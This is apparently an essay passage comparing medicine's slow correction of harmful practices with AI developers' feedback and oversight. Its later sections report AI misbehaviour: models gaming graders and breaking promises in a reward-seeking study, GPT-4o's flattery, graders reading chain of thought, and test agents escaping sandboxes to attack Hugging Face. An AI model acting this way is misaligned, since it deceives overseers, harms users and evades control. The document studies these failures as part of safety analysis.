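Kelsey kept thalidomide off the American market, but many Americans still took it. Merrell had legally sent more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 doctors for what it called clinical trials, and about 20,000 patients took them, according to *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. At least 207 were pregnant. The official count was 17 deformed babies, but the journalist Jennifer Vanderbes concluded in a 2023 book that the drug had probably harmed scores of Americans.

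Senator Estes Kefauver had been trying without much success to tighten the drug laws when the news about thalidomide revived his bill. President Kennedy signed it on 10 October 1962. According to Clarke's *50 Years*, an FDA history, a company now had to show through "adequate and well-controlled clinical investigations" that a drug was effective as well as safe. It also had to wait for the agency's explicit approval, whereas previously it could sell a drug if the agency did not object.

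Kelsey was very capable, but so were many of the doctors who prescribed thalidomide in 46 countries. Unlike them, she gained nothing from the drug's success and could refuse to approve it without first proving that it was dangerous. The same arrangement failed later, when the FDA approved the lethal heart drugs encainide and flecainide.

The new law also had drawbacks. The FDA approved an average of 46.2 new drugs a year before the law and 15.7 a year in the decade after it. Some of the missing drugs would have been useless, but patients who might have benefited from the others could not know what they had lost.

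### Intravenous feeding and the wait for fish oil

Some babies cannot digest food and need all their nutrition through a vein. Doctors have kept such infants alive this way since 1968, but long-term use often damages the liver. For decades, soybean oil was the standard fat in the mixture used in the United States.

In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his warnings about AI, used this case to explain how a society of able people can keep doing something terrible. He argued that soybean oil was killing babies and that a fish-oil product called Omegaven would save them, but that American rules kept doctors from using it, while European doctors could. In his account, this can happen without anyone being stupid or wicked, because researchers get little recognition for the large studies that would settle a question, the public can't tell a true alarm from the many false ones, and no one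 can change the rules alone. If he is right, making each person in the system smarter would help little.

Yudkowsky quoted a comparison of babies who already had liver damage. Of 42 who received fish oil, three died and one needed a liver transplant. Of 49 who received soybean oil, 12 died and six needed transplants. The rates of death or transplant were about 10% and 37%.

But the evidence that fish oil itself made such a difference is weaker than he suggested. The two studies behind the drug's American approval compared 82 children on fish oil with 41 earlier patients on soybean oil, and did not assign treatments at random. The earlier patients could receive up to three grams of fat per kilogram a day, while the fish-oil group could receive at most one, according to FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information*. Any difference between the groups could come from the kind of oil, the dose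 or general improvements in care. *Nutrition in Necrotizing Enterocolitis and Following Intestinal Resection* cites one study in which cutting soybean oil to one gram reduced liver disease, and later studies in which the lower dose only seemed to slow the disease.

Yudkowsky blamed the balance between two families of fats, omega-6 and omega-3. Omegaven's label warns that nobody has shown that this balance is responsible for patients' results, or that the drug prevents the disease. Still, he was right to suspect the fat. Rochling (2021), in *Intravenous Lipid Emulsions in the Prevention and Treatment of Liver Disease*, describes it as a well-established contributor to the disease, which usually has several causes.

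He also wrote that in 2012 only one American hospital, in Boston, could provide the right formula. But Texas Medical Center's *New drug helps reverse liver damage in preemies* (2018) reports that Texas Children's Hospital treated nearly 300 babies with Omegaven in the decade before its approval. Access was still difficult and unequal.

The FDA approved Omegaven on 27 July 2018, 14 years after doctors first used fish oil emulsions against the liver disease. It approved the product as a source of calories and fatty acids for children who already had the disease. In AAP News' *FDA OKs first injectable fish oil triglyceride emulsion for parenteral nutrition* (2018), agency staff explained that the studies were not designed to show that fish oil was as good as soybean oil, or better. For the approval, they relied on the children's normal growth and on what scientists knew about the calories in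 fat.

Some children probably died because of the delay, though the studies are not good enough to estimate how many. Yudkowsky's argument about institutions still holds after his medical claims are corrected. Rules requiring good evidence before sale helped keep thalidomide out of American pharmacies, and similar rules slowed the spread of a product that hospitals were already using to treat very sick babies.

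### Which correctives worked fastest

The table lists these three cases with the earlier ones. The dates are approximate, and the last column is a judgment, since several causes usually acted together.

| Practice | Start | First strong contrary evidence | Abandonment | Main cause of the change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bloodletting for pneumonia | Antiquity | 1835 | Largely by 1860, with traces until 1947 | A new view of the body |
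| Delivering babies with contaminated hands | Long before 1790 | 1795 and 1847 | 1880s | Antiseptic surgery |
| Radical mastectomy | 1894 | By 1965 | 1970s | A milder rival operation, with pressure from patients and a trial |
| Lobotomy | 1935 | No decisive study, but early critics | Mostly in the 1950s | A rival treatment, chlorpromazine |
| High oxygen for premature babies | Early 1940s | 1952 | 1954–55 | A randomised trial |
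| Putting babies to sleep on their fronts | 1950s | 1970, firmer by 1986 | 1988–92 | A review of existing studies, then public campaigns |
| Thalidomide in pregnancy | 1957 | November 1961 | 1961–62 | One doctor's investigation, then government action |
| Surgery on newborns without proper pain relief | Uncertain | 1987 | From the late 1980s | Trials and a mother's campaign |
| Encainide and flecainide after heart attacks | 1980s | 1989 | From 1989 | A randomised trial |
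| Soybean oil as the only intravenous fat for babies with liver disease | 1960s | 2000s | Partial, especially after 2018 | Special access, then approval of an alternative |

Randomised trials brought the fastest changes, but only when they measured the harm itself and doctors could respond by doing less. Doctors could turn down the oxygen or stop prescribing flecainide without waiting for a new treatment, although restricting oxygen had dangers of its own. But large trials took time to organise, and the harm continued while doctors argued about whether to run them.

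A new theory was much slower to end a harmful practice. Semmelweis had good figures but no convincing explanation for them, and obstetricians mostly waited for Lister's antiseptic methods, which came with a theory about germs. A rival treatment such as chlorpromazine could end a practice more quickly because doctors could abandon the old treatment without admitting that they had been wrong, but this depended on someone happening to invent the new one.

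Patients succeeded when they could reach the public and had some evidence to support them. Jill Lawson had newspaper coverage and Anand's trials, while the poor women of Vienna had neither, although they had understood the danger first. Thalidomide is the only case in which a regulator prevented much of the harm in advance.

### Refuted claims and the deaths of leading scientists

Some of these practices lasted long enough for a generation of doctors to be replaced, but none ended mainly because its defenders retired. There is some systematic evidence on how slowly scientists give up a refuted claim and how much leading figures hold a field back.

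Two famous studies from 1993 linked vitamin E to less heart disease, but a large randomised trial found no such benefit in 2000. For *Persistence of Contradicted Claims in the Literature* (2007), Athina Tatsioni, Nikolaos Bonitsis and John Ioannidis sampled articles from 1997, 2001 and 2005 that cited the 1993 studies, and rated each one as favourable to vitamin E, unfavourable or undecided. Half of the 2005 articles were still favourable.

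They found the same with two other refuted claims. Trials in the mid-1990s had contradicted the idea that beta-carotene prevents cancer, yet 62.5% of the sampled articles citing a well-known paper in its favour still supported it in 2006. The figure for the claim about oestrogen and Alzheimer's disease was 61.7%. Supporters of vitamin E often argued that the trials had used the wrong patients or doses, but those of beta-carotene did not discuss the contrary trials.

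People who still believe a claim are more likely to cite the paper that made it famous, so these percentages overstate how many scientists were unconvinced. Citing a paper also harms nobody directly. But trained researchers wrote these articles for journals with expert reviewers, and many of them either did not know about the best evidence or did not mention it.

The physicist Max Planck remarked that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents die. Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin tested something close to this in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019). They searched a list of nearly 13,000 eminent American life scientists and identified 452 who had died while still active. They used the similarity of published articles to map the small fields in which each had worked, then compared these with fields whose eminent scientists had lived.

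After a star's death, the number of articles by the star's former collaborators fell by about a fifth. Articles by other scientists rose by about 8%, and an unusually large share of these became highly cited. Many of the newcomers came from outside the field and drew on different earlier work. Few of the stars had been in a position to block grants or publications, so the economists think that outsiders had mostly been reluctant to challenge a leader in the field.

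The study suggests that a very accomplished person can discourage useful challenges without meaning to. If so, a field's most admired experts may make its errors last longer. But the 8% rise is modest and concerns articles rather than treatments, and the study does not show that the dead scientists were wrong.

### Whether greater skill ended any of these practices

Defenders of the competence argument can reasonably reply that experts corrected most of these practices. Fisher was a surgeon and Anand a children's doctor. Heart specialists helped run the trial that showed their own drugs were harmful, and Patz and Silverman were specialists in the kind of medicine they were testing. An amateur could not have designed the cooperative trial or measured stress hormones in a baby weighing less than a kilogram. Kelsey's question about pregnancy came directly from her research on quinine. Without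 skilled insiders, many of these practices would have lasted longer.

But the people who were wrong were skilled too. Fisher's opponents were also accomplished surgeons, and it was experienced nurses who turned up the oxygen at night. They feared that babies would die without it, and restricting oxygen probably did kill some. No practice in the table ended because doctors became better at carrying it out. More skilful surgeons did not make the radical mastectomy save more lives than the simpler operation, and better incubators made the blindness more common.

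Silverman's experience with ACTH most clearly separates a doctor's skill from the correction of his error, because the same doctor was first wrong and then right. He was no more skilled when he ran the trial than when he treated the first baby and watched its eyes recover. The trial let him compare treated babies with similar babies who did not get the hormone, and he was willing to accept the result.

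## Whether AI builders get the feedback that doctors lacked

Silverman needed a randomised trial to learn that his hormone treatment did not work. An AI developer can often run a comparable test in days by copying a model, changing one thing in the copy and giving both the same tasks. The two models start out identical, whereas Louis's readers had to wonder whether one group of patients was older or sicker than the other.

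Doctors corrected harmful practices soonest when they had prompt feedback, similar untreated patients for comparison and a measure of the harm itself. It also helped when patients could report harm, critics could speak without losing their jobs, and someone independent had the power to act. The harm also had to be limited enough for people to recover and change course. AI developers have far better feedback and comparisons than doctors had, but they are closer to the doctors' position on the other conditions.

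### What AI developers can do that doctors could not

AI builders' clearest advantage over doctors is speed. A paediatrician with 50 newborns a year was unlikely to notice that front sleeping tripled a risk of one in 1,000. If a company's model has ten million conversations a day, a fault that affects one in 100,000 would occur about a hundred times daily. The company can also withdraw the model within days if it runs on the company's own computers.

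Developers can also look inside their systems by recording the numbers that pass through a neural network while it works and training a second program to recognise patterns in them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which Anthropic used such a program to monitor Claude Opus 4.8. In about 5% of the training episodes Anthropic sampled, the program detected signs that the model was taking account of how its work would be graded, although the model had written nothing about it. Anaesthetists in 1985 had no comparable way to check whether a paralysed baby was in pain.

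All this helps only with faults that somebody is watching for. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, OpenAI has claimed that it learned of its agents' attack on Hugging Face only when Hugging Face told it days later.

Some effects of AI also have no comparison group. Facebook can give one ranking system to half its users and another to the rest, and compare how long each half stays on the site. But if the feed changes a country's politics, the change affects both halves, so neither can serve as a comparison group.

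### How airliners became safe

LeCun's favourite comparison is with jetliners. He told TIME that they became very safe through decades of fine-tuning and careful engineering. The magazine's editors added a note that thousands of passengers had died as a result of this trial and error.

The first jetliner, the British de Havilland Comet, which entered service in 1952, illustrates how the learning worked. In January 1954 a Comet broke up near the island of Elba, killing 35 people. The airline grounded its Comets, engineers changed everything they thought might have caused the crash, and flights resumed in March. About two weeks later another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21.

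Government scientists then put a whole Comet fuselage in a tank of water and raised and lowered the pressure inside it to imitate flights. The cabin split after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights because the metal had fatigued near the corner of a window. De Havilland's engineers had run a similar test in 1953, after the Comet entered service but before these two crashes, and their cabin had lasted several times longer. But they had first raised the pressure in that cabin to about twice its working level. This stretched the metal slightly at its weakest points and made it more resistant to fatigue than the cabins passengers flew in.

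De Havilland's engineers were among the best in the world, and they had tested the part that later broke for the kind of failure that occurred. The testing version of the competence argument therefore failed in the industry LeCun holds up as a model. The correction version succeeded, but only after 56 deaths and with the help of outside investigators.

Aviation later made such outside help routine. A regulator must approve a new airliner before it can carry passengers. Public agencies investigate crashes, and under international rules their purpose is to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, which does not regulate them. Their regulator usually waives penalties for accidental violations that they report promptly.

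These arrangements can weaken. The American regulator let Boeing's employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two of the airliners then crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft within days of the second crash.

Pinker makes a broader claim about industrial, domestic and transport accidents, whose death rates have fallen by more than 95% since their peaks in the first half of the 20th century. He is right about the decline, but he gives engineers only part of the credit. In his account, governments and engineers used accident statistics to write regulations and improve designs. This was possible because accidents were frequent and each one killed only a tiny share of the population, so others could learn from it.

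Steam power followed a similar course. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) recounts that engineers first improved steam engines by tinkering, with little theory. As they raised pressures and temperatures, fatal accidents led the British and French governments to investigate, and engineers began to need thermodynamics to keep the engines safe. AI developers can predict fairly well how a larger training run will change a model's average error, but they have no comparable theory of how the model will behave in unfamiliar situations.

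### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor expect society to correct AI gradually, as it corrected earlier technologies. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they distinguish inventing an AI method from using it in work where mistakes could do serious harm, and they expect such use to spread over decades. They argue that a system would have to prove reliable in less important decisions before anyone trusted it with an important one. If a robot was sent to fetch paperclips quickly and it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it.

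Their best evidence comes from self-driving cars, which took more than two decades to develop because companies could not safely let cars learn from large numbers of real accidents. Waymo, which expanded cautiously, has the best safety record and leads the market. Its rival Cruise was more aggressive and lost its licence, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that safety caused much of this difference in success, and that regulators helped because they could revoke a company's permission to operate.

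They don't claim every industry works this way. When a car crashes, people can usually trace the harm to a product, and the maker's reputation suffers at once. But researchers still disagree about how much harm social media feeds do, and regulators have been slow to act. In the early decades of the car, few people held even carmakers responsible for safety.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero and that more research could settle it. They compare it with an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the question. Unlike astronomers, though, AI developers may increase the risk by studying it, because they learn how very capable systems behave partly by building them.

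Their essay also places the risk mainly in deploying AI, not in developing it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were running on experimental models that OpenAI was still testing. Slow and careful adoption can't protect people from a system that does damage before anybody adopts it. The attack does support another of the essay's recommendations, to strengthen the defences of whatever an AI system might attack.

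### Models that learn to please their grader

Developers can measure a model's ability quickly, because a program it writes either runs or fails. They have no equally direct measure of alignment, so they infer it from how the model behaves in tests. During training, an automated grader scores the model's work. Training may produce a model that does what its developers want, or one that does whatever it predicts the grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, the two models behave identically.

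Højmark and colleagues, a team from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, devised a way to tell them apart. They generated thousands of false documents, such as news articles and company memos, and trained two copies of a model on them. The first copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing a task at all costs and OpenAI leaders who wanted honesty. The second copy's documents reversed these preferences. The first copy should be more honest if the model serves its developers, and the second if it serves the grader.

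The researchers needed the parties' preferences to conflict because a simpler design had failed. When the documents described only one party's preference, models inferred that other people wanted the same thing. They also avoided stating the preferences in each task's instructions, since a capable model might disbelieve such statements or treat them as a test.

They applied the method to four saved versions of OpenAI's o3, all from one training run that aimed to improve ability and included no safety training. They began with harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks, and trained 36 copies of each version. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions followed the style the grader supposedly preferred more strongly. Results changed little for conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as those between users and OpenAI's leaders. The increase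 was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and uncertain on the other two.

The researchers then tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but needed the tool to finish its task. The table gives the share of about 300 runs in which the model broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Trained to believe that the grader rewards finishing the task | Trained to believe that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
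| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version had already broken its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any of the documents, so the documents did not make it more deceptive. Its behaviour changed when it learned that the grader wanted honesty, and a developer who saw only the 9% figure might conclude that training had made the model honest. A second test, in which the model could escape bad consequences by falsifying regulatory reports, showed a similar pattern.

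These versions of o3 are not the ones the public used, and the beliefs were artificial. Højmark's team also tested the method on three other models, deliberately trained to please the grader, OpenAI's leaders or users. It worked well for the first two but often failed to identify the third. The researchers also could not rule out an unnoticed difference between the sets of documents. Still, these limitations do not easily explain a gap that grew from 16 to 78 points within one training run.

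The heart drugs in CAST also looked good on a misleading measure, the number of premature heartbeats. But a model can change its behaviour because it is being measured, while heartbeats don't change because a doctor is recording them. Højmark and colleagues give an example in which a newer model, GPT-5.5, treated a conflict between grader and user as a test and sided with the user for that reason. They chose such examples for illustration, so the examples don't show how common the behaviour is.

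The study also supports the optimists, because doctors could never make such a clean comparison. OpenAI helped publish an unwelcome result about its own model, and Bouillaud did not do the same for bloodletting.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues give a more general reason why tests may mislead. Training data seldom determine a single solution, so two networks can score equally well while computing their answers differently, and the difference may appear only in situations unlike the training data. Under the theory they draw on, training can also settle on a simple rule that fits the data slightly worse than the complicated behaviour the developers intended. Their paper is a position paper, not an experiment, and it leaves open how often this happens in large models.

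### Showing that a rare failure will not happen

A test can prove that a model can do something, but safety often requires proof that it will never do something. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that AI researchers have good methods for the first kind of proof and poor ones for the second. A score of 99.9% counts as excellent in most AI research, but for safety the 0.1% of cases the model failed are more informative, because a catastrophe could be among them.

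Commercial aircraft engineers aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take about three billion hours without such a failure, so they rely on calculation instead. If a control system fails once in 100,000 hours and an independent backup fails equally often, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. Multiplying the two rates is valid only because engineers know how often the parts fail and have designed the backup so that one cause is unlikely to disable both.

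An AI developer can similarly assign a second model to watch the first. But if similar training gave both models the same blind spot, multiplying their failure probabilities is no longer valid. Navaie accepts that a numerical target like aviation's makes no sense for AI alignment yet, because nobody has the failure records to support it, and proposes requiring stronger evidence for a safety claim as the possible harm becomes larger and harder to reverse.

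Navaie also examined ten papers on alignment to see how well current research meets this standard. Nine discussed the limits of their findings, but only four reported worst-case or adversarial results. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside attempt to break its main claim. Navaie coded all ten papers alone, and the sample is small enough to be compatible with up to 28% of alignment papers citing such a check. The finding still suggests that independent checking is not yet normal.

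No finite set of tests can cover everything people might ask a general-purpose model to do, so demanding complete proof would stop all development. Navaie answers that clinical trials have made claims about treatments more reliable, even though they can't cover every kind of patient either.

### Whether the people affected can complain

Users of AI can complain much more effectively than the poor women of Vienna could. They can post a bad answer online within minutes or switch to a competitor, and journalists are eager for such stories. Companies therefore have a strong reason to fix faults that people notice and can trace.

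People are less likely to report a harm they enjoy. Someone who receives a flattering but wrong answer may rate it highly, and if the developer trains on such ratings, the system will give more answers like it. A person who loses a job or loan because of an AI system may never learn that the system was involved.

Complaints may also stop while the problem remains, just as muscle relaxants hid newborns' pain without relieving it. Developers commonly respond to bad behaviour by training the model against it, but Højmark and colleagues warn that this may change only the model's predictions of what graders will reward in that setting.

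### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Employees can often see a danger before users do. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in autumn 2026. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both sides of the dispute that followed.

OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said on 9 October that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." It did not say what the three had done.

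The researchers had sent a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and made it public. Korbak said he was told he was fired for the way he had communicated with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI had itself brought METR in to investigate the attack on Hugging Face, and Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. According to the letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes that OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

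Outsiders can't settle this without knowing what information was shared. Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee can break a rule while doing valuable safety work. OpenAI also has good reason to guard its secrets, especially when people as different as Christiano and LeCun think AI companies have poor security.

The effect on other employees depends less on who was right. The three researchers fear that the way OpenAI communicated about their dismissal has discouraged open disagreement. Employees who can't tell which disclosures to an outside investigator will get them fired have reason to disclose less. By contrast, an American pilot who reports a mistake to NASA knows the rules in advance. California passed a law in 2025 that protects some AI employees who report catastrophic dangers to public authorities or managers, but it does not clearly cover what they tell a private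 evaluator such as METR.

Koch (2026) argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the dismissals expose the risks of self-policing. Koch helps AI whistleblowers and so is not neutral. But the argument doesn't depend on the three being innocent, because a company that investigates its own critics will have trouble convincing outsiders even when it is right.

### Outside testing, required and promised

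Frances Kelsey could keep thalidomide off the American market without proving it was dangerous. The main AI laws passed so far give regulators less power before release. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and to report serious incidents. The EU's AI Office can run its own evaluations, but developers do not need its approval to release a model. A voluntary code that accompanies the law calls for independent evaluators, with some exceptions.

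California's 2025 law requires large developers to publish their safety procedures, report critical incidents and disclose how much they involved outside evaluators, but it does not require them to involve any.

Companies have promised more than these laws demand. In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations for that phase: Apollo Research, METR, the research group Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. The programme has rules on conversations with employees, conflicts of interest and publication.

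Transluce, one of the evaluators, describes its task in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff will work at OpenAI for six weeks and judge how well the company's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by means its builders did not intend. They will report to the company and to the public. This is useful work of the kind Navaie found missing, because it examines the tests as well as the model.

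Critics told NPR that the programme falls far short of what Altman had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the programme does not provide employee-level access, but he welcomes the choice of evaluators and points out that nobody forced OpenAI to do this. OpenAI presents the programme as meeting its commitments under an agreement with the White House and does not mention Altman's pledge.

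It is reassuring that METR is still one of the evaluators after the dispute over Korbak. But the evaluators are less independent than crash investigators, who don't need an airline's invitation, because OpenAI can decide whether to continue the programme. Apollo Research is also OpenAI's partner in studies such as the one on graders.

A government can still act after the harm is done. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over its safety claims and its testing of dangerous models, as reported in Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). The suit relies on general laws against public nuisances and unfair business practices. The attorney general alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it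 knew about. No court has yet ruled on these allegations. If they are true, the state's investigators had much less access to the evidence than the scientists who tested the Comet.

### Errors that allow no second attempt

A company can withdraw a model from its own computers but not from other people's. Meta gave away its language models while LeCun was its chief AI scientist, and anyone who downloaded a copy can keep it. A company also can't withdraw a model that prevents people from switching it off, as the agent in Russell's coffee example would.

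Physicists faced the possibility of an irreversible error during the Second World War. In 1942 Edward Teller, who was working on the theory of the atomic bomb, suggested that the explosion might heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse. If the fusion released enough energy to ignite the surrounding air, the fire could spread through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe, a physicist working with Teller, soon concluded that this could not happen.

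The calculation compares the energy fusion would add to hot air with the energy the air would lose as radiation. Teller and two colleagues set it out in a 1946 Los Alamos report. Losses exceeded gains at every temperature, even on pessimistic assumptions about how readily nitrogen reacts. The margin narrowed to a factor of about 1.6 at extreme temperatures, but no bomb then under consideration could heat enough air that far. Teller and his colleagues still recommended further work, because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

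The physicists were right, and their conduct is good evidence for the competence argument. They thought of the catastrophe before the test, tried to refute one another, and had a definite quantity to calculate.

Los Alamos made a serious mistake eight years later. On 1 March 1954 it tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons, but the bomb produced 15. They had assumed that lithium-7, the more common of the two kinds of lithium in the fuel, would contribute almost nothing, but fast neutrons split it and produced tritium, which added to the fusion. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat with 23 men aboard, one of whom died that September.

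The error was in an assumption, so the designers' arithmetic may have been perfect. Such errors matter for any very small estimate of risk. Suppose a careful argument puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but one in 1,000 such arguments contains a serious undetected mistake. If the chance of catastrophe is 1% when the argument is mistaken, the overall risk is about 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000. That is 10,000 times the stated figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is mistaken.

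Defenders of gradual testing can answer that AI developers can use each generation of models to help make the next one safe, rather than relying entirely on one calculation. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares object, in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that an AI system weak enough to test safely differs from one that could kill everybody, much as a test on Earth differs from a flight to Mars. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, replies that they never make clear why the two should differ so sharply. If abilities grow gradually, methods that work on one generation may continue to work on the next.

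Kraus is right that nobody has shown such a break to be inevitable. But Castle Bravo was itself one step in a series of tests. The United States had exploded a hydrogen device fueled by liquid deuterium in 1952. Bravo was its first test of a hydrogen bomb with solid fuel, and the designers had learned nothing about lithium-7 from the earlier success. They survived the mistake and corrected their later predictions because the explosion, though two and a half times as large as they expected, was still limited.

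## Errors AI developers have made and how they were found

Like the designers of Castle Bravo, AI developers have so far survived all their mistakes. Several companies have published detailed accounts of what went wrong, so we can test the competence argument against the developers' record. But the companies wrote most of these accounts themselves, and the accounts can't include errors that nobody has found.

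### A reversed sign in 2019

In 2019 a team at OpenAI was developing the now-standard method of training language models on human ratings. Its members included Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, so hardly anyone understood the method better. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) describes how one of the team's models went wrong overnight.

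The model had to continue passages from books in a cheerful way. People compared its continuations, and a second network learned from their choices to predict a rating, r, for any text. Training then adjusted the model to raise the score

r − β × KL

where KL measures how far the model's writing has moved from that of the original model, and β sets how much this counts. The penalty keeps the text natural. In an experiment without it, a model ended up writing strings like "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

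While reorganising the code, someone introduced a bug that reversed the sign of a language model's reward. Usually that would produce gibberish, because the reward includes a penalty for moving away from natural text, and reversing it would encourage the model to do so. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty itself, so the penalty still worked as intended. The model in effect maximised −r − β × KL, where r is the score based on human ratings and β × KL is the penalty. It kept writing fluent English while learning to produce the text people would rate worst. Raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, and the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening.

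The researchers were asleep and noticed the error only after training had finished. They suggested letting any rater halt a run, as any worker in Toyota's factories can pull a cord to stop the production line. The model was an experiment, so it did not harm the public.

This error resembles LeCun's example of a car without brakes, because anyone who read the output could see it. Very capable people still made it, but they found it within a night.

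The same team made a subtler mistake that lasted longer. They trained models to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. Raters preferred one model's summaries to human-written ones in 96% of comparisons for Reddit posts and 84% for news. But the model was mostly copying, and took whole sentences from the original 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news. The researchers think raters may have looked mainly for copying, which is quick to check, and admit they failed to notice and penalise the copying during training. It did little harm and kept most of the summaries accurate, but the ratings did not reveal that the model had learned something other than what its builders wanted.

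### The flattering update to GPT-4o

Six years later a similar gap between ratings and real quality reached the public. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people and agreed with them far too readily, a fault that researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that it also encouraged anger and impulsive actions. When someone posing as a person with an eating disorder asked it to celebrate hunger pangs, ChatGPT answered, "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew", according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*

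OpenAI combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when its staff tested them separately. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the score the model learned from. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main training signal, which had limited flattery. In its first explanation, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

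The update passed OpenAI's automated tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none named sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, yet the release process included no test for it. The company gave the test and trial results more weight than its testers' unease and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

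The user trial was very unlikely to catch this fault because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The same kind of feedback had just been used in training, so a model that had learned to please people was bound to do well. The heart drugs in CAST had passed a similarly circular test. At OpenAI, the most independent check came from testers who trusted their own impressions, but the company gave them less weight because they had no numbers to support those impressions.

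OpenAI corrected the error quickly. Users complained, and by Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the old version, which took about a day. Nobody has measured how many people the update harmed in the five days it was in use. OpenAI promised to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a release, even if user metrics look good.

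So competent developers failed to catch this error in testing, though they corrected it well after release. OpenAI acted faster than Facebook, which had needed years to abandon clicks as a metric. But GPT-4o's flattery was so crude that users joked about it, and milder flattery might have lasted much longer.

### Training mistakes that no user could see

Developers disclose some training mistakes only in system cards, which describe a new model's tests and known faults. In the card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, Anthropic reported that it had accidentally left out a set of training examples meant to make the model resist harmful instructions. Testers noticed that early versions obeyed such instructions too readily, and Anthropic largely fixed the problem before release.

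In April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed a mistake that was harder to notice. Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read this "chain of thought" for signs of bad intentions. The chain of thought is useful evidence only if training doesn't reward the model for reasoning that looks good. Because of a technical error, the programs that graded the model had access to its reasoning in about 8% of training episodes. The error also affected two models that Anthropic had already released.

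Anthropic could not say how much difference this had made. The effect may have been small, but the error damaged one of the main tools for finding other errors. Users can't report this kind of error as they can flattery, because only the developer can discover that a grader has been reading text it shouldn't.

### How OpenAI missed the attack on Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software so that it could choose safeguards. It ran them without the protections on the models customers use, because these would have hidden the models' full ability, and relied on sandboxes to contain them. OpenAI had tested the sandboxes and believed that the agents could not reach the internet and that agents on separate tasks could not communicate. It was wrong on both points, and in July the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.

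The dates in the table come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and two news reports, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* and Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What people did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | The significance does not reach those who later lead the response |
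| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and staff trace it to the message board | On-call staff decide that the test can continue |
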